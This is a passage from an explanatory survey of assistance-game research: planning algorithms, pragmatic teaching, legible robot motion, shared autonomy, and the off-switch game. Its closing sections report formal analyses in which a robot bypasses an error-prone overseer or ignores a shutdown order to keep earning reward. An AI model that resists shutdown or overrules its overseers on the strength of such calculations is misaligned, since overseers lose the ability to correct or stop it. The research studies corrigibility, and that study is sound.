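For example, suppose that one unit of meat is ready, two rounds remain, and the robot plans to wait now, then make tomatoes if the person made tomatoes and bread otherwise. If she wants soup, she should make tomatoes, because the robot will then make the second unit while she makes the bread. She can't get soup with any other move. If she wants a sandwich, she can either make bread or wait. The algorithm finds the best move for each recipe separately and never has to compare whole rules.

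Once the robot's plan is fixed, what the person does when she wants soup doesn't affect her reward when she wants a sandwich, so the best rule is a list of the best action for each goal. With ten recipes and four actions, finding this rule takes 10 × 4 = 40 evaluations for each robot plan and kitchen state, whereas the coordinator would have tried 4¹⁰, or about a million, rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the modified update still finds an optimal policy. The planner now searches over only |Aᴿ| actions, which reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

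The update also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. The maximum can give way to an average over whatever she might do:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(aᴴ | Q_H) · Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ).

Here π_H is any human model, such as Boltzmann rationality, that gives the probability of each action as a function of the Q_H values. The person may make mistakes, but she still has to choose with the robot's future responses in mind.

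Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration with both updates in a kitchen with two ingredients, where each player has three actions.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

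The modified method was about 60 times as fast as the standard one with two recipes and about 3,500 times as fast with three. With four or more recipes, the standard method used up the machine's 16 GB of memory. Both methods scaled worse with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

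Exact planning is still infeasible for larger kitchens, so Malik and colleagues put the same update into two approximate algorithms. One of these, point-based value iteration, plans only for a sample of possible beliefs. Given an hour of computation, the standard version found a policy worth 0 with five ingredients, while the modified version reached the best possible value, 0.9025, with five, six and seven ingredients.

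POMCP estimates the value of each action by simulating many games. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.43 with the standard update and 0.63 with the modified one, though individual runs varied widely. One kitchen the researchers solved had about 10¹⁰ states. In another game, where a Mars rover collects rocks for a scientist, the standard version ran out of memory as soon as the rover could take more than one step per turn. With two steps per turn, the modified version found the optimal policy in under two hours.

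### Why a pause can mean soup

The 2016 reduction assumes that the person and the robot agree on a full set of rules before the game begins. Without that agreement, the robot has to guess what she wants, she has to guess what the robot believes, the robot has to guess what she thinks it believes, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, which appeared a year before the modified update, avoids this regress by using an idea from cognitive models of teaching. Its method looks for a way for the person to act and a way for the robot to interpret her actions that are each correct given the other.

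The players are a noisy person who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward that the pair can expect when the robot's belief is b and the person wants θ. Each turn then has four parts:

1. The person sees the beginning of the robot's move aᴿ and chooses her own action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).
2. The robot sees her action and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) · b(θ), using the probabilities from step 1.
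3. On the next turn, the robot makes the move with the highest expected Q under its new belief.
4. Q itself is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next turn, which starts from the new state and the new belief b′.

The definition is circular because the person's choice probabilities depend on Q, Q depends on the robot's new belief, and the new belief depends on her choice probabilities. A fixed point is a set of choice probabilities and a rule for updating beliefs that each produce the other. The algorithm starts at the last turn, where Q is just the reward, and works backwards, finding a fixed point for each earlier turn.

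In the paper's example, a person and a robot can make soup or salad together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad.

On her second turn she waits. A literal robot assumes she acts as if the robot already knew her goal, and it learns too little from the pause to change its mind. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make that clear. It concludes that she wants soup, so it purées the tomatoes. She acts the same way with both robots, which differ only in how they interpret her actions.

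In a simplified version of that turn, the robot gives soup a probability of 25%. The person can add spinach, which commits them to salad, or wait, after which the robot finishes whichever meal it thinks more likely. The right meal is worth 1, and β is 5.

Assume first that the robot will make soup if she waits. If she wants soup, waiting is worth 1 and adding spinach is worth 0, so she waits 99.3% of the time. If she wants salad, the values are reversed and she waits 0.7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, waiting raises the probability that she wants soup from 25% to 98%, so the robot makes soup, as assumed.

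Now assume that the robot will make salad even if she waits. Both of her actions are then worth 0 if she wants soup and 1 if she wants salad. Either way she is equally likely to wait or add spinach, so the robot learns nothing from seeing her wait. The probability of soup stays at 25% and the robot makes salad, so this assumption is self-consistent too.

The same game therefore has two equilibria. In one, a pause signals that the person wants soup, while in the other it signals nothing and she never gets soup. If the person is noisier, only the worse equilibrium remains. At β = 1 she waits 73% of the time when she wants soup and 27% of the time when she wants salad. A pause then raises the probability that she wants soup only to about 48%, and the robot still makes salad.

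Equally good equilibria can also conflict. For example, a raised hand could mean tea in one and coffee in another. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives the example of red and blue buttons used to ask for red and blue objects, where the reverse pairing satisfies the equations as well as the natural one. People tend to settle on the more salient convention, and a robot computing its policy alone would need some way to pick the same one, a problem the paper leaves open.

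In simulated games with four recipes, which the robot initially considered equally likely, the pair cooked the right one much more often with the pragmatic-pedagogic solution than with standard IRL, in which the person ignores the robot's inferences and the robot interprets her actions literally.

| Person's rationality | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
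| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the IRL pair does slightly worse than a cook who guesses one of the four recipes at random and then makes no mistakes, and the pragmatic-pedagogic pair does hardly better. At β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair beats even the IRL pair with a perfectly rational person.

These simulations change the person and the robot together, so they don't show which change caused the improvement. Malik and colleagues separated the two effects in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, by pairing simulated people who did or did not teach with robots trained to expect different kinds of people. Averaged over all the robots, people who taught got the right recipe in more than 90% of games, even when their choices were noisy. People who did not teach got it in about 70% of games if they were rational and 41% if they were noisy.

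Most of the benefit came from the teaching, as it did for the human learners in the coloured-tile experiment. A literal robot that expected a rational person succeeded in 100% of games with a rational teacher and 97% with a noisy one, matching the pragmatic robots. Only the literal robot that expected noise did worse, succeeding in about 75% of games with either kind of teacher.

The teaching in Malik's solutions can look odd. In the sandwich-or-soup game, the robot begins by preparing meat. A person who ignores the robot's inferences might start with any ingredient if she wants soup, and with meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. If she picks evenly among these and prepares bread, the probability that she wants soup falls only from 50% to 40%, which leaves the robot unsure. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues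 describe waiting as pure signalling, since it adds nothing to the meal but is less likely to confuse the robot than preparing any ingredient.

They also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained on assistance games and one on IRL. The two robots succeeded about equally often with two, three or four recipes, but the robot trained on assistance games did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The evidence is weak, because the participants were mostly young men with technical backgrounds, each game lasted two rounds, and the experimenters told people in advance which robot expected to be taught. Several participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot.

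### When one round of reasoning is enough

Planning takes much less computation with the modified update, but it is still hard. The reduced problem resembles a POMDP, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* notes that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. Researchers later turned to deep learning for larger games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead asked which games are simple enough to solve exactly while the robot is working.

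Their example is the block-building game, in which a literal robot that starts with a probability of 1/4 for the person's true goal ends up building the other shape. Let b be the robot's initial probability for her true goal, the shape that requires a block at the side. Even if she is perfectly rational, placing that block can raise the robot's belief only to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

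The robot still completes the L at b = 0.25, because this value is 0.4. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the limit an inference ceiling. Lazarski's Princeton thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026), proves that such a bound holds however rational the person is.

With two possible goals, suppose that k actions are equally good for the true goal and m actions are equally good for the other, and that the person's action is among the best for both. The robot's belief in the true goal then can't rise above

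m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

If the same actions are best for both goals, m equals k and the belief doesn't change. This happens when the person puts down the first block, which both shapes need.

Their remedy is a short chain of imagined players. H0 is a person who works as if she were alone. R1 is a robot that assumes it is watching H0 and makes occasional mistakes. H2 is a person who chooses her moves knowing how R1 will respond. R3, the robot that actually does the work, assumes it is watching H2.

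R1's mistakes are essential for H2's choice to reveal her goal. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. At b = 0.25, an R1 that never made mistakes would complete the L whatever the person did. H2 would then earn the same from both moves, so her choice would reveal nothing about her goal.

An R1 that sometimes errs does so more often after a block at the side, where it is less certain (its belief is 0.4), than after a block on top, which it takes as proof of the L. With its rationality set to 1, it follows a block at the side with another at the side 40% of the time, but follows a block on top with another on top only 12% of the time. If H2 wants the other shape, the side move is worth 0.80 to her and the top move −0.24. If she wants the L, the side move is worth 1.20 and the top move 1.76. So she puts her block on top for the L and at the side for the other shape,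 and R3 can infer her goal from a single move.

If R1 is nearly perfect, the difference that H2 relies on almost disappears. When R1's rationality is 10, H2 gains only about 0.04 by choosing the right move if she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a person with limited rationality would then have to become exponentially more rational to keep her signal clear. The exact result applies in the limit of a perfectly rational person.

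In that limit, one pass through the chain is optimal for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, no two goals can share a best move for H2. Second, those moves must not reduce the pair's reward below what it would get if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair can do better than that, so there is no reason to continue the chain to H4 and R5. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|.

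The conditions exclude many games. They exclude the office-supplies game because the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to teach. They also exclude a kitchen with ten recipes and four actions, because there aren't enough actions to give each recipe its own move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case in which one move rules out some goals but leaves more than one possible.

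They also reply to Milli and Dragan's finding that a literal robot performs better when its model of the person is wrong. In their view, a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, whether or not its human model is accurate, and this gives people more control. They call the literal block-building robot incorrigible, meaning that no move by the person can correct its course, whereas with the pragmatic robot some move always leads to the shape she wants.

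This claim is about what a person could achieve, and she may not achieve it. Suppose again that b = 0.25 and that the person doesn't think about the robot. The literal robot always completes the L, so it is right 75% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right when she wants the other shape, but when she wants the L she puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong thing, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. With a person who teaches, the pragmatic robot is always right, while the literal robot stays at 75%. The pragmatic robot is easier to correct only for someone who knows, or works out, how it interprets her moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method in calculations on the two-shape game, not with people.

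### Learning a convention over many rounds

The methods described so far compute both players' policies before play begins. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies whether two players who start without a shared convention can learn a good one by playing repeatedly.

The game lasts T rounds. In each round the person learns her current goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her goal can change from round to round, but the sequence of goals is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on what the players do. Unlike the robot in the 2016 definition, this assistant sees the reward after each round, but not what its other actions would have earned.

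The measure of success is assistance regret. It compares the total reward that the players earned with the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds, chosen with hindsight. Finding that best pair is itself difficult. With ten goals and four actions each, there are 4¹⁰ ways for the person to act and 4⁴ ways for the assistant to respond, or about 268 million pairs. The researchers therefore compare the players with a fraction α of the best total:

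regret = α · (best total in hindsight) − (total earned).

The algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the algorithms guarantee that the players' average approaches at least 0.57.

The fraction comes from a property of the problem called submodularity. Once the assistant has settled on a response to each of the person's actions, she has a menu of action pairs and picks the best one for her goal. (The modified Bellman update uses the same separation.) Adding a pair to the menu never hurts, but it helps less when the menu is already long. For example, a menu that already offers a good soup gains little from a slightly better one. For submodular problems, well-known efficient algorithms come within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best choice.

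The players still have to arrive at their policies separately. The person runs a planning algorithm that rarely changes her policy, which lets the assistant keep up. The assistant runs a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each action she might take, and each copy learns the best response to that action.

The regret of these algorithms grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round, measured against the 63% benchmark, shrinks as T^(−1/4). If both players agree beforehand on a code that uses a sequence of her actions to specify a complete policy for the assistant, regret grows only as √T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. After a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000. Whether the players can reach the √T rate without agreeing on a code in advance is an open question.

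No efficient algorithm can do better than the factor of 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve efficiently, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP. For any larger fraction, a polynomial-time algorithm has regret that either grows almost as fast as T or becomes unmanageable as the number of goals and actions increases.

The guarantees are informative only over long runs. With four actions for each player, the bound multiplies T^(3/4) by 4^(5/4) × 4^(3/4) = 16, ignoring logarithms and an unstated constant. After 10,000 rounds that product is 16,000, which exceeds the 10,000 points available, so the bound is uninformative for so short an interaction unless the constant is small. The guarantees also require the person to follow the prescribed algorithm, which she could not do using her own judgement. Each round consists of a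 single exchange, so the paper leaves open how to learn when one goal governs a long series of moves, as when two players cook a meal.

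## Reaching for an object: robots that show and read intentions

In the kitchen games, the robot learns about the recipe from the ingredients the person chooses. People clearing a table together learn each other's intentions sooner, from the way a hand moves before it reaches anything. Roboticists have studied both how a robot arm should move so that a person can tell what it is reaching for and how a robot can tell what a person wants it to reach for.

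### Motion that shows its goal

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal expects. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal, such as which of two nearby bottles a robot arm is reaching for, infer it quickly and confidently. The paper compares predictable motion to the usual scrawl in a person's diary, which a friend would expect to find there, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting people use when someone else has to read the page.

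One path can be both predictable and legible when the bottles are far apart. But the straight paths to bottles that are close together look nearly the same for most of the way, so the expected motion reveals little about which one the robot is reaching for.

To calculate what an observer will infer, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she expects the robot to move efficiently. A cost function C gives each path a number, such as its length, and the path with the lowest cost is the most predictable. Costlier paths are possible but exponentially less likely, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole movements. Once the observer has seen the hand move from its start S to a point Q, she gives goal G the probability

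P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) · P(G).

Here V_G(X) is the lowest cost of getting from X to G, and P(G) is the prior. The exponent measures how much of the trip to G the hand has covered.

Suppose the bottles stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 5 cm to the left and one 5 cm to the right, and C is the path length in centimetres. The robot wants the right-hand bottle. If it goes straight there, then after 10 cm of forward movement it is 30.2 cm from the right bottle and 30.6 cm from the left one, and the observer gives the right bottle a probability of 60%. If the hand instead moves sideways as it advances, so that it is directly in front of the right bottle by that point, the distances are 30.0 cm and 31.6 cm, and the probability is 84%. This detour adds less than 1 cm to the whole trip, but it makes the movement a clearly inefficient way to reach the left bottle.

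The legibility score of a path ξ averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* along the way:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) shrinks over time (it can be the time remaining), so early certainty counts for more. Dragan and Srinivasa's algorithm starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it in small steps that raise the score. The result looks like exaggeration, a standard animation technique, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. The path bends more when the objects are closer together. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend either way would suggest one of its neighbours.

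With two objects and the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa use, which penalizes high speeds, the algorithm also widens the path without limit, because every further swing away from the other object raises the score a little. A real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken or had some other goal. The formula leaves out these possibilities because it divides all the probability among the listed objects. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore allow only paths with C[ξ] ≤ β, a limit they call a trust region.

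### What observers infer

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between predictable and legible motion with 432 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects, along either a predictable or a legible path. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well it matched their drawing, from 1 to 7. They rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher on average. This difference held for the dot and the human arm, but for HERB the legible path matched expectations at least as well.

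The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A single cost function can't match all these observers' expectations, and Dragan and Srinivasa list finding the right cost function as their first open challenge.

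Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored nothing for a wrong answer and more for an earlier correct one. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable paths, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

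In a second study, 320 people watched the dot follow one of seven paths, from the predictable path up to one with a β of 320. Legibility rose until β reached 40, then levelled off instead of falling as expected, apparently because people watching the widest paths mostly answered at the very start or waited until the dot arrived. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of a path. Viewers were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than at either extreme. At 320 they were also more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

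In all of these studies, people only watched. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) measured how a robot's motion affects a joint physical task. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Purely functional motion, which reaches the goal without collisions but is planned without regard to the observer, could harm coordination, making the work less efficient and lowering people's opinion of the collaboration. Later studies, reviewed in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), found that legible motion can also make a robot seem safer and more trustworthy and lead people to give it more informative feedback.

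### Helping a person steer

A robot can also infer a person's goal from how she moves. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm toward an object, and the robot adds its own movements to help, though only she knows which object she wants. Steering the arm without help is laborious because a joystick controls two dimensions at a time and a robot hand moves in six, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch which dimensions the joystick controls.

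The usual approach is predict-then-act, in which the robot infers the user's goal and then helps her reach it, often only after its confidence passes a threshold. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead models the robot's task as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal. The robot keeps a belief over all the goals, shifts probability towards the objects that her steering approaches, and chooses movements that are good on average under that belief. It can therefore help before it knows the goal. For example, if there are three bites of food on a plate, the robot can point the fork downwards before it knows which one she wants, because all three require it.

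Solving this POMDP exactly would be too slow for an arm that must respond immediately, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimization, or QMDP. For each goal g, the robot computes Q_g(x, a), the value of taking action a in state x if the goal is g and the robot knows this from the next step onwards. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a),

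where b(g) is its current probability for g and the sum runs over the goals. This replaces one hard POMDP with an ordinary MDP for each goal. With a simple cost based on distance, the system could update its prediction and its help 50 times a second.

A drawback of this shortcut is that the robot never acts just to gather information. Suppose its hand is where the paths to two equally likely cups split. Heading for one cup takes 5 seconds if the guess is right and 13 if it is wrong, or 9 on average. Asking the person takes 2 seconds and the trip then takes 5, for a total of 7. But the approximation assumes that the robot will know the goal after any step, even a pause. The robot therefore estimates that pausing for one second and then reaching for the cup would take 1 + 5 = 6 seconds, so it pauses instead of asking. If the person does nothing, the robot will keep pausing and never ask. This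 matters less when a person is steering continuously, because each push of the joystick gives the robot information without its having to ask.

### Speed and preference

Javdani and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), compared the POMDP method with predict-then-act in three user studies. In the first, ten people steered an arm to grasp objects. They were faster with the POMDP method and used the joystick less, but they felt more in control with predict-then-act and tended to prefer it. The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (POMDP), though with so few people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. One user was slightly faster with the POMDP method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

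Preferences went the other way when the task was harder. In a study with 22 able-bodied people, participants lined up a fork above one of three bites of food. Predict-then-act gave no help for 69% of the time, because the robot could not tell which bite the user wanted until she had done the hard part, turning the fork to face down. Its help began after 29.4 seconds on average. With the POMDP method, people finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds, and eight of the 22 never switched modes. Participants succeeded more often with the POMDP method than with predict-then-act, and ranked it higher. Javdani and colleagues suspect that people give up control more willingly when the robot takes over a tedious part of the job.

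The feeding study also tested unassisted steering and a fully autonomous robot. The autonomous robot was the fastest, but it picked the bite itself, and one user complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". People felt less in control the more the robot did. On average they ranked unassisted steering above both predict-then-act and full autonomy, although these differences were not significant. With the POMDP method, if the camera slightly misjudged where a bite was, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it.

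In the third study, 26 people tied ribbons around four boxes while HERB stamped them. The predict-then-act robot chose a box once it was 50% confident about where the person was going, and then stopped tracking them. The researchers counted coming within 8 cm of the robot's hand as a collision. Eight people had a collision with this robot, and twelve had one with a robot that followed a fixed order. The POMDP robot kept adjusting and had no collisions, but it moved more slowly, so the job took 65.9 seconds, compared with 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for the fixed order. Participants gave lower ratings after a collision, but ratings did not differ significantly between methods. The POMDP method was therefore faster only in the two studies in which people steered the arm.

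### How close this comes to an assistance game

Shared autonomy is close to an assistance game, but like the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, it treats the person as part of the environment. The robot assumes that she steers towards her goal in a fixed way, whatever help she expects.

Some users in the grasping study did not fit this model. They let the robot do most of the moving and steered only enough to direct it to the right object. One person never steered along one of the axes in any trial with the POMDP method, because the robot always moved in that direction by itself. In a full assistance game, the robot would expect people to adapt this way. It could then take the absence of a correction as a sign that it was going the right way, much as the pragmatic cook interprets a pause.

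Legible reaching reverses the usual roles in an assistance game, since the robot has the private information and the person infers it. The arm behaves like a pedagogic human, and the observer, who expects efficient motion, is like a literal robot. Legibility is also an objective in itself, whereas in an assistance game a signal is useful only if the partner can act on it. For example, a detour that reveals the robot's goal is wasted if nobody else is about to reach for a bottle. Dragan and Srinivasa leave open how to balance legibility against predictability in each situation.

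Some recent work combines the two directions. In the formal game, the person can always work out what the robot believes, but someone using a joystick can't. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the arm therefore moves in a way that reveals which object it thinks the user wants. A study with 15 people and a physical arm compares this with ordinary assistance when two objects are so close together that the arm starts toward each in nearly the same way. The researchers measured effort and asked how intuitive the robot was. In simulation, they had stopped the arm halfway to ask about its transparency, but they didn't do this with the physical arm because it could have been unsafe. The physical trials are therefore a weaker test of whether people can read the robot's belief.

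Other researchers study how much a robot should exaggerate its movements. Several use diffusion models, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) makes legibility adjustable and tests this in simulated reaching. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier diffusion method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene was and for needing someone to tune legibility by hand.

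A robot also has to show the intention that matters to the person watching. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway may find it more useful to know which side it will pass on than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that signal one or the other, including some that change their signal in response to the person's movements.

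*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and that it explicitly give way or ask for clarification when motion can't resolve an ambiguity. A robot that relies on hindsight optimization alone would need a separate rule for when to ask, because its planner assigns no value to the information it would gain.

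## The off switch: when an uncertain robot lets itself be stopped

A robot that plans properly under uncertainty, unlike one that relies on hindsight optimization, has a reason to check with a person before it acts. The same reason can lead it to leave her in control of its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this happens.

The worry behind the off-switch game is that a robot with a fixed goal may stop people from switching it off, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so disabling the switch helps it succeed. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Soares and colleagues tried to build in corrigibility by adding a term to the robot's utility function, but at best this made the robot indifferent between disabling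 its switch and switching itself off.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a robot is considering clearing out someone's garage. Let U be the value of this to her. She knows U but can't fully write down her preferences, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing her, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

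A rational person lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can get only max(E[U], 0), by acting if the average is positive and switching itself off if it isn't. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0 either. The gain from waiting is

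Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0.

If the robot would otherwise have acted, Δ is the average harm that her veto prevents, and if it would otherwise have switched itself off, Δ is the average benefit that her approval recovers. Δ is zero if the robot is certain of U, or even just certain that the plan is not harmful. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later used the result to argue for machines that are unsure what people want.

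Suppose there is a 60% chance that the garage is full of junk she wants to be rid of (U = +50) and a 40% chance that she treasures what is in it (U = −50). Acting yields 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 on average. Waiting yields 0.6 × 50 = 30, because she stops the robot in the bad case. The gain of 20 from waiting is the 40% chance of harm multiplied by the loss of 50 that she prevents. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the garage holds junk, acting yields 49 and waiting yields 49.5, so the gain shrinks to 0.5.

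The robot waits only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off or leave it running whatever U was, waiting would yield 5 on average, and the robot would do better to act, which yields 10 on average.

### People who press the wrong button

Now suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε. A good clearance goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting yields

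0.6 × 50 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 50 × ε = 30 − 50ε.

Acting still yields 10, so waiting is no longer better once ε reaches 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than it is. A robot that is 99% sure should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, and a robot that is certain should bypass anyone who errs at all.

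Even a robot that is confident in its plan can do better by waiting for a human's decision if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of earning 50 and a 1% chance of losing 2,000. Acting yields 29.5 on average, and waiting yields 49.5 − 69.5ε, where ε is the human's error rate. The robot should then wait if the human errs less than about 29% of the time.

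Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

In their analysis, people follow the Boltzmann rule, so they make more mistakes when less is at stake. With π(U) as the probability that the person approves an action worth U, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

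Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to approve a slightly better action. A correction is any answer that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. Even with a perfect judge, the net gain falls quickly as the robot's uncertainty σ shrinks. At μ = 10, it is about 15 when σ is 50, 0.8 when σ is 10, and 0.04 when σ is 5.

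Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered normal beliefs and Boltzmann errors unrealistic and showed that neither is necessary. Five numbers settle the robot's choice, whatever its belief and whatever kind of mistakes the person makes. They are the probability p that the action is good, its average value g when good and −h when bad, and the probabilities that she judges correctly in each case, r₊ for good actions and r₋ for bad ones. Waiting is worth

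p · r₊ · g − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · h.

(The theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but the proof gives this version.) The formula separates two kinds of mistake that a single error rate lumps together. In the garage example, where acting yields 10, it gives these values:

| The person | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Waiting yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| is always right | 100% | 0% | 30 |
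| is too lenient | 100% | 30% | 24 |
| is too strict | 70% | 0% | 21 |
| approves everything | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| vetoes everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The robot never has a reason to bypass an overseer who approves every good plan, however many bad ones she also approves. But it does have a reason to bypass one who vetoes more than two thirds of the good plans, even if she also vetoes every bad one. The robot's incentive to accept oversight is therefore weakest when the overseer is overly cautious.

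To fit these mistakes into game theory, Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who errs as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find this artificial and object that the robot in that model never learns her preferences. In their version, she first compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then decides whether to serve a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose.

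Benavoli and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times, with 30 noisy comparisons each time. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, never left the choice to her. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, with varying precision, all sometimes did, and they made similar decisions. The researchers conclude that a rough measure of uncertainty is far better than none. They also show that if communication carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will decide without consulting even a perfectly rational person.

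Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the amount of noise in that reading. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions, because the robot still had to choose a sensible one to propose.

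### Many rounds and costly questions

The game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the human. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined what happens when these assumptions change.

Their repeated game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, a and b. Each use of a loses 1 point and each use of b earns 1, but the robot knows neither value. It proposes a, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game the robot would obey, since it now knows that a is harmful. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose b in the next. If the person approves b, the pair can earn 99 points, whereas a robot that shut down would earn nothing.

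The problem arises because she has only two answers. Freedman and Gleave add a third, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. She would now say "wait" if any other action were worth trying, so the robot can infer from a shutdown order that none is, and it has no reason to stay on.

Repetition also makes human error a bigger problem. The robot may propose plans spanning many rounds, and people are worse at judging long plans than single actions. A robot that accounts for this has more reason to overrule them. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking people to approve only small, simple steps. One reader replied that small steps aren't necessarily easy to judge, since nobody could tell whether a particular string of bits was safe to send over the internet.

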